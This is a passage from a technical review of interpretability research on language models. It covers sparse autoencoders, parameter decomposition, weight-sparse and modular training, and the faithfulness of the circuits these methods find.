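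Built-in parts can also compensate for each other, which is called *self-repair*. Suppose head A raises the score of "Okafor" by 3 and head B raises it by 1. When a researcher ablates A, B's input changes, and B raises the score by 3. The total falls only from 4 to 3, so A seems to contribute 1 when it normally contributes 3. Comparing the ablation with what A writes directly to the residual stream would expose the discrepancy, but it wouldn't show which parts belong together. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (Vigouroux and Sharkey, 2026) cites several studies in which networks had redundant mechanisms for a single task.

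### Learned features and their limits

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) were the main attempt to find better parts, and by 2025 researchers had extended them in two ways. A *transcoder* predicts a feed-forward layer's output from its input by activating a few features from a large dictionary and adding up their contributions. Each feature therefore connects what activates it to what it adds to the output, whereas an SAE feature describes the activity at one point. A *cross-layer transcoder* also lets each feature contribute to the outputs of all later feed-forward layers, which suits operations that span several layers.

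Researchers can then draw an *attribution graph* for a prompt. Its nodes are the active features, and each connection shows roughly how much one feature directly influenced another. For "The capital of France is", a graph might connect a "France" feature and a "capital city" feature to one that promotes "Paris". Attribution graphs improve on lists of influential neurons because they show intermediate steps and their order.

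But the features don't fully reproduce the model. Bushnaq and colleagues cite a test in which researchers replaced one layer's activity in GPT-4 with a reconstruction of it from an SAE that had 16 million features. GPT-4 then predicted text only as well as it had after using 10% of its training compute.

The features also depend on choices that have nothing to do with the model. With a larger dictionary, a single "opening bracket" feature may become three, for brackets in Python, LaTeX and HTML, which is called *feature splitting*. When Bushnaq and colleagues enlarged their transcoders' dictionaries from about 4,000 features to 32,000, the number of features in use rose almost in proportion. The text used to train an SAE matters too. Vigouroux and Sharkey cite SAEs trained on narrow subjects that found rare concepts missed by SAEs trained on broad text. Barez and colleagues list further problems,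 including duplicate features and dictionaries that change with the random starting point.

Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that SAEs, probes and even causal analyses can give plausible explanations of networks with random weights. A readable feature is therefore weak evidence of a mechanism unless the same method does much worse on an untrained network. The title refers to a 2009 study in which neuroscientists showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner and found "activity" related to social emotions, because they hadn't corrected for running thousands of tests.

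Even with perfect features, the weights would be hard to read. In the earlier example, chess moves, Welsh place names and chemical formulas shared two dimensions, so any part that reads the chess direction also has a connection of −0.5 to Welsh place names. The model has no rule that Welsh place names suppress chess, though the connection looks like one, and it has no effect if the two never occur together. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) calls these connections interference weights and reports that many connections between features in Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, went unused across millions of tokens.

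Activity can also mislead researchers about where the model learned an ability. In *Weight Patching*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) copied the weights of single heads and neurons from a model trained to follow instructions into its base model. The weights that did most to recreate the instruction signal were in early layers. Heads in the middle layers mainly collected the signal and passed it on, although their activity would make them look important.

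An attribution graph alone isn't enough to calculate the model's output, and each connection is valid only for one prompt. Like attribution patching, the graphs also rely on linear approximations, so they can show a weak connection from a signal to a head that already puts 99.9% of its attention on "France", even if removing that signal would send the head's attention elsewhere.

### A return to neurons

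Researchers may have given up on neurons too early. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata argues that researchers misread the classic examples of polysemantic neurons. Many of these examples came from an old image model whose last layer had almost no interpretable neurons. Cammarata found that later improvements to the architecture, with no change in size or training data, made at least 99% of that layer's neurons easy to interpret.

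The companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), looks at the language model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Setting the weakest 92.2% of its expert-neuron activations to zero on each pass raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. Most neurons had either one role or one that mattered far more than the others. Given a written description of a neuron, another model could tell passages that activated it strongly from random text with 95% accuracy.

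Part of the disagreement is about whether to describe a neuron by its inputs or its outputs. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that responds to questions about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and about the Gospel of John. The neuron looks polysemantic if described by its inputs, but it promotes "John" in response to both. In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

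These results weaken the case against neurons, but the Qwen result comes from a mixture-of-experts model. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) tested two other mixture-of-experts models and found that expert neurons looked unusually selective only on the tokens the router sent them. Sorting the same tokens with a standard clustering algorithm made the neurons look almost as selective, so much of the effect came from measuring the neurons on a narrow range of text.

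The same study tested dense models, again allowing a 2.9% rise in error. The smallest Gemma 3 model needed 37.9% of its neurons on each token, and the largest needed 21.5%. But the largest has far more neurons, so the number needed rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. Nobody can follow 286,000 neurons per token, however clear each one is. A description in terms of neurons also leaves out the attention step. Neurons may be good building blocks, but researchers would still have to group them into mechanisms.

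### Splitting a matrix into simple pieces

Parameter decomposition divides the weights themselves. The basic piece is a rank-one matrix, the simplest kind there is, and the pieces of a weight matrix W approximately add up to it:

W ≈ Σ U_c V_cᵀ

Each piece, or *parameter subcomponent*, has a direction V_c that it reads and a direction U_c that it writes. Given an input x, it measures how much of x lies along V_c and writes U_c multiplied by that amount. If V_c is (1, 0) and U_c is (0, 2), the input (3, 5) gives a reading of 3, and the piece writes (0, 6).

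Dividing a model's weights into its real mechanisms is difficult because any matrix can be split in endless ways. For example, the matrix that returns every pair of numbers unchanged can be split along the axes, into one piece that copies the first number and another that copies the second. It can also be split along the diagonals, into one piece that copies the part of the input along (1, 1) and another that copies the part along (1, −1). Both pairs of pieces add up to the original matrix.

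| Input | Pieces needed, split along the axes | Pieces needed, split along the diagonals |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 2 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 2 |
| (1, 1) | 2 | 1 |
| (1, −1) | 2 | 1 |

To tell which split is right, we need to look at the inputs as well as the weights. If the model only ever receives (1, 0) and (0, 1), the first split needs one piece for each input, while the second always needs both. Parameter decomposition looks for a split that uses as few pieces as possible for each input. There can be more pieces than the matrix has rows or columns, so the method can in principle separate mechanisms that overlap in superposition.

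Bushnaq and colleagues train the pieces to meet four aims:

- They add up to the original weights. A leftover piece holds any difference, and training keeps it small.
- Each input needs only a few of them.
- On any input, removing the others, in any combination, leaves the model's output the same.
- Each piece is simple.

Restricting pieces to rank one doesn't guarantee the last aim. Suppose one mechanism reads V₁ on French text, another reads V₂ on computer code, and both write U. Their sum, U(V₁ + V₂)ᵀ, is also rank one, so a single piece could do both jobs. The researchers therefore penalize pieces that are needed for many inputs. Even so, some of their pieces seemed to take part in two unrelated computations, depending on whether the reading was positive or negative.

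### Why every combination of ablations matters

To determine which pieces are needed for an input, the researchers train an additional network to give each piece a *causal importance* between 0 and 1 at every token position. A piece with importance 1 has to stay, while one with importance 0 can be removed wholly or partly and the model's predictions should hardly change.

Removing all the unimportant pieces together isn't a strict enough test. Suppose piece A raises the score of a closing bracket by 5 on one prompt, and piece B lowers it by 5.

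| Piece A | Piece B | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| kept | kept | 0 |
| removed | removed | 0 |
| kept | removed | +5 |
| removed | kept | −5 |

The last two rows show that both pieces matter, although neither seems to if we compare only the first two. This is important when we combine explanations of different prompts. If a second prompt needs A but not B, a model built from the pieces that either prompt needs would include A and leave out B. That model would get the first prompt wrong, even though both explanations had seemed correct.

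The strict test also rules out a useless kind of explanation, in which each training text gets its own piece, made to produce the right output for that text alone. Keeping only the matching piece for each text would reproduce the model's outputs perfectly, but we would learn nothing about how the model works. Such an explanation fails the test because other pieces are switched on at random, and their outputs would spoil the predictions.

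The trained model has almost 10,000 pieces, so nobody can test every combination of removals. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) introduced an earlier method that tested random combinations and worked on models only slightly beyond toy size. The 2026 method adds an adversary, an optimiser that searches for the combination of removals that changes the model's output most. Training then adjusts the pieces and their importance values so that removing that combination changes the output less.

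The researchers don't want to require that the pieces withstand every possible attack. In theory, an adversary could combine many tiny, accidental effects of unused pieces into a large one, so this requirement would rule out explanations that are good for almost every practical purpose. The researchers have not settled how much robustness is enough.

### How well the pieces reproduce a small model

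The model they decomposed has four layers and 67 million parameters, of which about 28 million are outside the vocabulary tables. They allowed its 24 weight matrices to be split into a total of up to 38,912 pieces. After training, 9,972 pieces were in use, and an average token position needed 205 of them, or 2.1%.

They tested how well the model predicts new text with different pieces switched on. To interpret the error, they found the point in the original model's training when its predictions were equally good.

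| Pieces switched on | Prediction error | Training compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All the pieces | 2.72 | 82% |
| Needed pieces, plus random fractions of the rest | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only pieces with an importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only pieces with an importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

The fourth row is closest to what people want from an explanation, because it includes only the pieces that the method identifies as relevant. It recovers just 12% of the training compute, but that figure makes the result look worse than it is, since the last part of training usually brings small improvements. The original model's uncertainty is equivalent to choosing among 15 equally likely tokens, and the reduced model's to choosing among 19. The result compares well with the SAE that recovered 10% when it replaced one layer of GPT-4, because here the pieces replace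 every layer. But GPT-4 is a much larger model, and the two percentages may not be comparable.

The adversary exposes a more serious weakness. Bushnaq and colleagues measured the change in predictions with the KL divergence, which is 0 if two models predict the same thing. The adversary could raise it to 0.83 after 20 steps of searching and to 40.2 after 320, by which point the predictions had completely collapsed. Some combinations of supposedly unneeded pieces are therefore vital, and it is unclear how often a researcher would remove such a combination by accident.

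Feature splitting, on the other hand, seems to be much less of a problem. The researchers ran the method with between half and four times as many possible pieces, and each run ended with 6,500 to 7,000 in regular use. This stability suggests that the divisions come from the model, though it doesn't show that each run finds the same ones. Vigouroux and Sharkey report that the pieces from two runs of the full decomposition had an average similarity of 0.48 for the directions they write and 0.51 for the directions they read, where 1 would be a perfect match. Two runs may divide one mechanism in different, equally good ways, but this is only moderate agreement for pieces that are supposed to be the model's real mechanisms.

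### Attention operations that span several heads

The decomposition is particularly useful for attention. A head's attention from one position to an earlier one depends on a score, and the pieces of its query and key matrices split that score into separate terms:

score = Σ (reading of query piece) × (match between the pieces) × (reading of key piece)

The sum covers every pair of a query piece and a key piece. A pair's match can differ from head to head and also depends on the distance between the two positions. One pair can therefore act in many heads at once.

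Like many language models, this one has a head in its second layer that attends mostly to the previous token. Bushnaq and colleagues traced this behaviour to one query piece and one key piece, both active on more than 96% of tokens. Together, the two pieces direct attention towards recent tokens in most of the layer's six heads. Ablating the query piece sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended to them strongly, while ablating any other query piece in the layer had no visible effect.

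The same query piece also works with another key piece, which responds mainly to punctuation, brackets and line breaks. Together they make several heads attend to the last boundary in the text. So the "previous-token head" does more than one thing, and other heads share its best-known function. A researcher who studied the heads one at a time would find several partial mechanisms and might not realise they belonged together.

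Other pairs are more specialised. One detects a verb such as "is" or "seems" and looks back for "it", as in "it seems likely". The pair sometimes connects a verb to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence. This looks like a flaw in what the model learned, and any accurate definition of the pair's function must include it.

### How the model predicts "her"

Given "The princess lost", the model assigns a probability of 0.586 to "her". To find out why, Bushnaq and colleagues kept only the pieces needed for that one prediction, again with an adversary removing combinations of the rest. They were left with 150 pieces and traced the two strongest paths through them.

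The first path starts at "princess", where pieces in the first feed-forward layer respond to female names and other words about women. The last attention layer generally attends to the previous token, so it carries this information from "princess" to the next position, "lost". When the researchers ablated the piece that writes the information at "lost", the model's top prediction changed to "his". The second path starts at "lost", where it responds to a verb and makes a pronoun of any gender more likely.

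They then repeated the search without random or adversarial removals and found a much neater circuit of six pieces, almost exactly the ones in these two paths. With only those six pieces on, the probability of "her" was 0.895, higher than in the full model. The circuit also worked when they replaced "princess" with "lady". By the formula of Barez and colleagues, its sufficiency would be 0.895/0.586, or about 1.5.

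But when an adversary could switch other pieces back on, the probability fell below 0.0005. The six pieces promote "her" but don't suppress the parts of the model that promote other words, which the full model also has to do. A small circuit can therefore score very well on a sufficiency test and still leave out most of the computation. This problem probably affects many published circuits, because researchers often find them by removing everything else at once.

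The larger circuit isn't a complete explanation either. Under a short adversarial search, its 150 pieces gave "her" a probability of only 0.443, and the researchers didn't try to interpret all of them. The circuit for "The prince lost" has 160 pieces and shares 95 of them with the princess circuit, including the path from the verb. When the researchers ran the princess prompt with the six main pieces from the prince circuit, the model predicted "his". They suggest that the model defaults to the male pronoun unless something in the text overrides it.

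### Editing the weights by hand

If a piece really reads one thing and writes another, changing what it writes should change the model in a predictable way. Bushnaq and colleagues tested this on a piece that is active on the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in `:)`, but usually not on colons elsewhere. When they replaced its write direction with one that promotes the letter "o", the model began to complete emoticons as surprised faces.

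The researchers also made the same change with ordinary training, using small add-on matrices. When trained on 947 examples, the matrices caused fewer side effects than the hand edit, both near the emoticons and in other text. With 10 examples, they did better only near the emoticons. The researchers had also picked a task with unusually clean pieces. The hand edit is good evidence for their description of the piece it changed, but it doesn't show that hand editing is a practical tool.

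Vigouroux and Sharkey carried out a stricter test on a model with 12 layers. Python programmers usually write "import numpy as np" and "import pandas as pd". They decomposed only the parts that the model uses for these two lines, left everything else as one large piece, and found 248 pieces. They then chose two pairs of pieces, each with one piece specific to numpy and one to pandas, and swapped what the two pieces in each pair output. The edited model completed numpy with "pd" and pandas with "np", while its predictions on most other text barely changed. It still predicted "np" and "pd" normally in unrelated contexts.

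This is strong evidence because training never rewarded the pieces for working after an exchange. The researchers tried no other pairs, so they didn't pick a lucky success from several attempts. But a memorised abbreviation is an easy case, and they expect removing general knowledge from a model to take much more work.

### What if every input uses the same mechanisms?

Parameter decomposition assumes that a model uses different mechanisms on different inputs. Bushnaq and colleagues say that a network without this kind of modularity couldn't be separated into functional parts. The accuracy the model keeps when it uses only 205 pieces per position partially supports the assumption. This is better evidence than the small number of pieces itself, because training rewards using few pieces.

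If the assumption is false, the data may not determine how to split a matrix. Suppose a matrix returns its input unchanged, and the inputs are (1, 2), (3, 1) and (2, −5). Splitting it along the axes needs both pieces on every input, and so does splitting it along the diagonals, so the data give no reason to prefer either split. In the online discussion of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, one commenter similarly expected the method to have trouble separating many circuits in one layer if all of them ran on every token.

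Some parts of the model run almost all the time, including the pair that attends to recent tokens. That pair might perform one general operation or several that the method can't tell apart. If only routine operations like this are always active, researchers could treat them as one shared component and still explain the rest. But if a model's reasoning also depends mostly on circuits that are always active, the method would separate the specialised details and leave the most important part as a single block.

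Redundancy causes a different problem when either of two mechanisms is enough to produce the right answer. The method could mark the first as needed and the second as unneeded, and this would pass every combination of ablations, because the answer stays the same whether the second is on or off. The explanation would then omit a mechanism that actually runs. Vigouroux and Sharkey consider this problem unsolved for both the full and the targeted versions of the method. Self-repair, which makes ablating heads misleading, could therefore also hide parts of the weights.

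Finally, the pieces still have to be grouped into modules, because a mechanism usually needs several pieces from different matrices. Bushnaq and colleagues group pieces that tend to be important at the same token position, which can miss mechanisms that work across positions. In the "Dr Okafor" example, one head records the previous token at "Okafor", and the other acts at the second "Dr", so their pieces might never end up in the same group.

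### The gap in scale

The K2 Team's dense 32-billion-parameter model is almost 500 times as large as the one Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed, and Kimi K3 is about 42,000 times as large. If the number of pieces grew in proportion to the weights outside the vocabulary tables, the 32B model would have about ten million pieces, of which around 200,000 would be needed at each position. This rough projection suggests that people would need automated help to read the result even if the method worked perfectly.

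There is also evidence that it doesn't yet work well on larger models. In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) compared it with their own method, which learns features and weight pieces together. Each feature switches one piece on or off, and training checks the result at the matrix's output instead of the model's. They decomposed one matrix in each of three models. They then gave a language model four texts that activated a piece and one that didn't, and asked it to pick the odd one out, a test on which guessing would score 0.20.

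| Method | GPT-2 small | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cao and colleagues | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| Transcoder | 0.54 | 0.29 | 0.60 |
| Bushnaq and colleagues | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.22 |

In the two larger models, the texts that activated a piece from the older method had almost nothing recognisable in common. Cao and colleagues also applied their method to all 72 matrices of GPT-2 small, using 442,368 pieces. Removing one pair of pieces from a well-understood attention head largely suppressed the head's known attention pattern.

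The newer method achieves this by not requiring the pieces to add up to the original weights or to withstand arbitrary combinations of ablations. When Cao and colleagues added these requirements, the results were mixed or worse. The pieces are easier to recognise, but there is less reason to think that explanations of separate prompts will combine into a correct account of the model. On Qwen-3-8B, the method did no better than a transcoder on the odd-one-out test, so much of its readability may come from the features.

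Researchers can save computation by decomposing only the part of a model that matters for a chosen kind of text. Vigouroux and Sharkey extracted 1,638 pieces that the four-layer model uses for CSS, the language that sets the appearance of web pages. This took about 7% of the computation of the full decomposition. A model built from these pieces alone predicted CSS fairly well but mostly repeated "the" when given English. This approach could be used on larger models sooner, but the pieces describe only how the model handles the chosen text, so researchers have to know in advance which behaviour they want to explain.

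## Does training a model to be modular make it easier to explain?

Researchers who decompose a trained model are limited to the structure that training produced. They can instead change the training so that the model is already divided into parts when training ends. Some methods only discourage connections between the parts, while others also assign each part a function in advance.

### Penalising connections between clusters

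Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Training of Neural Networks aids Interpretability*, first measured how modular ordinary networks are. They sort a layer's inputs and outputs into clusters and calculate how much of the squared weight lies inside the clusters. They call this share *clusterability*:

C = sum of squared weights inside clusters ÷ sum of all squared weights

Suppose a layer has four inputs and four outputs, divided into clusters A and B, with these weights:

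| | Output 1 (A) | Output 2 (A) | Output 3 (B) | Output 4 (B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 (A) | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Input 2 (A) | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Input 3 (B) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Input 4 (B) | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The squared weights inside the clusters add up to 22 and those between clusters add up to 10, so C is 22/32, or about 0.69. Squaring makes strong connections between clusters count for more than weak ones. Removing the two weights of size 2 between clusters would raise C to 0.92, while removing the two of size 1 would raise it only to 0.73.

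With k clusters of equal size, weights without structure have a clusterability of about 1/k, so chance is 0.5 for two clusters. An ordinary image network reached only about 0.6 with two clusters, even though an algorithm had chosen the clusters to suit the network. The small language model Pythia-70m also scored 0.60 with two clusters, but with four it scored 0.24, slightly below the 0.25 expected by chance. Even 0.6 may overstate the structure, because the 1/k baseline assumes equal clusters. If one of the two clusters held 72% of the inputs and outputs, unstructured weights would also score about 0.6 (0.72² + 0.28²).

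To make a network more modular, Golechha and colleagues train it to minimise

prediction error − λC

where λ determines how much modularity counts relative to accuracy. They assign units to clusters arbitrarily, in consecutive blocks, since starting from the algorithm's clusters brought no lasting benefit. The method easily produces structural modules. After two passes of further training, Pythia-70m scored 0.98 with two clusters and 0.97 with four. A one-layer transformer learned modular addition (arithmetic that wraps around, as on a clock) perfectly with its clusters completely separate.

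Two interventions then tested the clusters for specialisation. An ON intervention keeps one cluster and switches the others off, which tests whether that cluster is sufficient for recognising, say, frogs. An OFF intervention switches off only that cluster, which tests whether it is necessary.

Training for modularity produced smaller circuits in the image networks. When the researchers removed every connection that a network didn't need for a given label, the ordinary network's circuits had 61% more parameters on average than the modular network's. The penalty acts directly on at most about 1% of the weights, so it must also have changed how the rest of the network was organised. But the modular networks' clusters were no more specialised by task than clusters in ordinary networks. In a version of Google's Gemma trained on chemistry questions, the clusters didn't specialise by topic, and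 the modular model performed worse.

Golechha and colleagues changed their paper's title along with its conclusions. In the workshop version, *Training Neural Networks for Modularity aids Interpretability* (Golechha, Cope and Schoots, 2024), and in the 2025 version, they report a benefit for interpretability. In a later version with a more neutral title, *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*, they conclude that the modules "do not yield the interpretability benefits that were expected". Its GPT-2 results are hard to use as evidence for either conclusion, because the main text says that only one or two of the four clusters can handle most examples alone, while an appendix says the same figure shows that three can.

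The lack of specialisation isn't very surprising, because the penalty encourages clusters to have separate connections but doesn't require them to do different jobs. Two clusters can receive the same information from earlier layers and do similar things with it, and later layers can mix their outputs. The model that learned modular addition seems to have used the same algorithm as ordinary networks, but with more clearly separated connections. The training satisfied the premise that little passes between the modules, but not the premise that each module does one kind of thing. Golechha and colleagues suggest that their measure may work at the wrong level of detail.

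An older method had already produced a clear example of this gap. *Seeing is Believing* (Liu, Gan and Tegmark, 2023) introduced brain-inspired modular training, which gives each neuron a position in space and penalises each connection by its length times its strength. It also occasionally swaps two neurons in the same layer if this shortens their connections. A small network trained this way on two unrelated formulas split into two separate halves, one per formula. A network trained on addition modulo 59 formed three separate modules, but removing any one of them reduced its accuracy from 100% to between 15% and 34%. Liu and colleagues compare the modules to voters. People could see the three modules, but they would have to describe one function that all three share.

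Nainani (2024), in *Evaluating Brain-Inspired Modular Training in Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested the method on handwritten digits. In the network trained with it, the circuit for detecting circles differed from the full network's output by 1.3 on average, compared with 8.9 in an ordinary dense network. But a plain penalty on the size of the weights, with no positions or swaps, reduced the difference to 2.3. For straight lines, the plain penalty did almost as well as the full method. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from having fewer connections, wherever they are.

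### Training with almost no connections

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, took this much further. They trained small transformers at OpenAI to predict Python code with most of the weights fixed at zero. After every training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the others to zero. They began with a dense model and gradually reduced the number they kept, until about 1 weight in 1,000 was left in the sparsest models. (Mixture-of-experts models are sparse in a different sense, since nearly all their weights are nonzero.)

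They then gave the models 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of nodes that could still do it when every other node was frozen at its average activity. A node is a very small part of the model, such as one neuron or one channel of an attention head. They required this set to reach an error of 0.15, which means giving the right answer a probability of about 86%.

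Circuits in a sparse model had about one sixteenth as many connections as circuits with the same task error in a dense model that predicted code equally well. To test whether a circuit was necessary for its task, the researchers deleted only that circuit, and performance on the task became much worse.

The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 connections. In the first layer, one neuron detects an opening quotation mark, single or double, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. Later, an attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second signal to the current position, where it raises the score of the matching mark. This description is a full functional definition, at least for this task.

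The circuit for closing nested lists gives stronger evidence, because researchers used its description to predict an unexpected failure. One attention head detects opening square brackets and averages this signal over the preceding text. When the average is high, a second head signals that the list is nested, and the model writes two closing brackets instead of one. To illustrate with invented numbers, two opening brackets in 8 tokens give an average of 0.25, and one gives 0.125. Two in 40 tokens give only 0.05, so the model should mistake a long nested list for a flat one.

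The full sparse model made this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability. The researchers could also fool the sparse model in the other direction by putting an unmatched bracket in a comment before a flat list. A reader could not have predicted either error from a label such as "counts nesting depth".

The researchers chose three tasks whose circuits looked simple and spent about a day on each circuit. The descriptions also cover only part of what the nodes do. The main components of the string circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses 9 of them. The six channels that count brackets have 283 such connections. Gao and colleagues found that only some of the nodes in the string circuit had the same meaning throughout the training text.

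### What sparse weights cost

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, both in training and in use. Gao and colleagues don't expect the method to produce a leading model. In a later post, *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Gao says that having to train a special model is a drawback, but that the team accepts it because the resulting circuits are so clean. With almost all connections gone, researchers can be sure that the remaining ones aren't just interference between overlapping features.

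For a model of a given size, removing more weights makes the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Making the model wider while keeping the same number of nonzero weights improves both. But Barez and colleagues still describe keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters as a challenge. The K2 Team's dense 32B model is roughly a thousand times larger than that.

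The researchers also tried to use a sparse model to explain a dense one. They trained the two together with *bridges*, small networks that translate one model's activity into the other's before each attention or feed-forward step. Training also rewarded combinations of the two, such as a computation that began in the dense model and finished in the sparse one, for behaving like the dense model.

In one test, the prompt contained a string that began with a double quotation mark. The researchers changed the sparse model's signal for the type of mark, translated the change through a bridge and applied it to the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single mark. A similar change to a signal for ending lines with a colon had a weaker effect. These tests show that a translated signal can control the dense model but, as with the supposed "carry variable"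 in addition, they don't show that the dense model normally uses the signal that way.

### Small circuits that misrepresent the model

Gao and colleagues find a circuit by looking for a small set of nodes that can do the task alone. *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) showed that this search can find computations that the full model doesn't perform.

Drori trained sparse models on short stories and largely reproduced the main result. On two of three tasks, the sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense model. On the third, choosing between a question mark and a full stop, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits, and the difference was smaller.

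Drori then searched for a circuit that would continue phrases such as "when Leo smiled," absurdly, with "is" if the name was male and "when" if it was female. The search found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time. The sensible version of the task, predicting "he" or "she", needed about 10 nodes. The larger size is some reassurance, but 30 nodes is still very few for a rule that the model had no reason to learn.

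In some circuits, the nodes also changed roles when Drori removed the rest of the network. In one circuit, a node signalled the gender of the first name in a sentence and directly affected the choice of pronoun. In the full model, the same node's activity at the last word didn't depend on that name at all, so a definition based only on the circuit would have been clear and convincing but wrong.

Another task was to complete sentences like "when Leo was at the store, Rita urged", where the pronoun should refer to Leo. The search used only sentences with one male and one female name. Two rules fit these sentences equally well:

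- Choose the pronoun that matches the first name.
- Choose the pronoun that doesn't match the second name.

The two rules make opposite predictions when both names are male or both are female. On such sentences, the full model gave the correct pronoun an average probability of 0.81, so it was mostly following the first rule. Drori repeated the search from 100 random starting points, and 77 runs found a circuit that did well on the original sentences. Many of these circuits gave the correct pronoun a probability near zero on the new sentences, as the second rule would. The same problem arose with "a bracket is open" and "exactly one bracket is open", but here the search itself often found a circuit that behaved like the wrong rule.

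Drori blames the search rather than the sparse training. Some of the trouble may also come from setting removed nodes to zero instead of to their average value, which Drori did because it gave smaller circuits. Using averages might have given more faithful circuits, but they would have been larger, with around 100 nodes just for matching a pronoun to a name. A commenter who works on parameter decomposition recommended removing random or adversarial combinations of nodes, as Bushnaq and colleagues do. Nobody has yet shown that sparse models keep their sixteenfold advantage under such a test.

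The bracket circuit is less vulnerable to this criticism than most circuits, because Gao and colleagues checked its predictions on the full model. The sixteenfold figure is more vulnerable, because it depends on counting connections in circuits the search found.

### How many single weights have a clear role?

Researchers can study one weight at a time on ordinary text instead of searching for circuits. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) remove a weight and record where in the text the model's predictions change most. They then give those places to a language model, which writes a short program meant to identify them, such as one that returns "yes" on the words "import" and "from".

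They test the program by putting the weight back only where the program says "yes":

recovery = 1 − (error with the weight partly restored − normal error) ÷ (error without the weight − normal error)

For example, the model's error might rise from 2.000 to 2.010 without the weight and fall back to 2.001 when the weight is restored only on "import" and "from". The recovery is then 1 − 0.001/0.010 = 0.9. Restoring the weight everywhere except on those words should recover almost nothing. A weight passes if the recovery is at least 0.75 in the first case and at most 0.25 in the second. The program must also output "yes" on no more than half of all tokens, because otherwise a program that always outputs "yes" would pass.

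The table shows the share of nonzero weights that passed, first on the text used to write the programs and then reliably across ten samples of new text.

| Model | Original text | New text |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code (Gao and colleagues) | 37.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, short stories (Drori) | 21.4% | 9.6% |
| Dense, short stories (Drori) | 13.2% | 1.5% |
| Dense, general text (Pythia-70m) | 12.0% | 0.4% |

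The abstract reports 12 to 31% for the sparse models, which is higher than these strict results. Using a different language model to write the programs could change the rates by up to 30 percentage points, but the order of the four models stayed the same.

The two models trained on stories make the fairest comparison because they have the same architecture. The sparse one has over six times the success rate of the dense one. But a single weight in a dense model usually has a tiny effect, which is hard to distinguish from noise. Part of the difference may therefore come from how large each weight's effect is, rather than how clear its role is. Comparing the sparse weights with the parameter subcomponents of a dense model would help separate these explanations.

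In the Python model, one neuron that responds to numbers had nine weights leading into it. Some of these weights mattered for one-digit numbers and others for two-digit or three-digit ones. So even when a neuron has a clear label, the weights leading into it can have different, more specific roles.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim state that their programs describe when a weight matters, not what it computes. Most programs check for certain tokens or look at the neighbouring word. They can't easily express conditions such as "inside an unfinished string", so some of the weights they failed to describe may also have clear roles. But even in models trained for this purpose, a short description of when a weight matters is available for only a minority of the nonzero weights.

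### Sparse activity instead of sparse weights

Limiting how many neurons are active at once may be a less demanding way to simplify a model. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a five-layer model on children's stories, allowing only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each layer to be active on a token. Given a short description of a neuron, another language model could identify which passages activated it with 86.6% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy was 60.5% for a dense model that predicted the stories equally well and 66.7% for a dense model of the same width, so the improvement came mainly from limiting the activity rather than from having more neurons.

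Having fewer active neurons makes a model's predictions worse, but extra width can compensate. Korznikov and colleagues estimated from 35 small models that cutting the number of active neurons from 64 to 8 requires about 2.3 times the width to keep the same error. This penalty is much smaller than the one for sparse weights, although the estimate comes from very simple text. They also found circuits for individual predictions, with a median of 12 neurons, but they did this by setting the other neurons to zero, a method open to Drori's objection.

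The model is also useful for testing other methods, because researchers know exactly which neurons contributed to each layer's output. A transcoder trained on one layer found directions with an average similarity of 0.71 to those the neurons write, where 1 is a perfect match, compared with 0.47 for a sparse autoencoder (SAE). Neither method fully recovered the neurons' directions, even though the model is unusually simple and both methods were given the right number of features in advance.

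### Giving parts their jobs in advance

All the methods so far leave the choice of specialty to training. Golechha and colleagues contrast their own approach with *gradient routing*, which lets researchers decide what each part will learn. In ordinary training, any example can change any weight. Gradient routing multiplies each change by a mask that depends on the example:

change in weight = −η × mask × ∂L/∂w

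Here η is the step size and ∂L/∂w is how much the error depends on the weight. Suppose researchers want to keep a model's knowledge of viruses in one group of neurons. For training text labeled "virology", they set the mask to 1 for that group and 0 for the rest of the model. After training, they can delete the group to remove that knowledge.

The mask guarantees that the labelled text changes only the chosen weights, but the rest of the model could still learn about viruses from unlabelled text. The chosen weights might also learn some general grammar or chemistry from the virology texts, and deleting these weights would then damage those abilities too.

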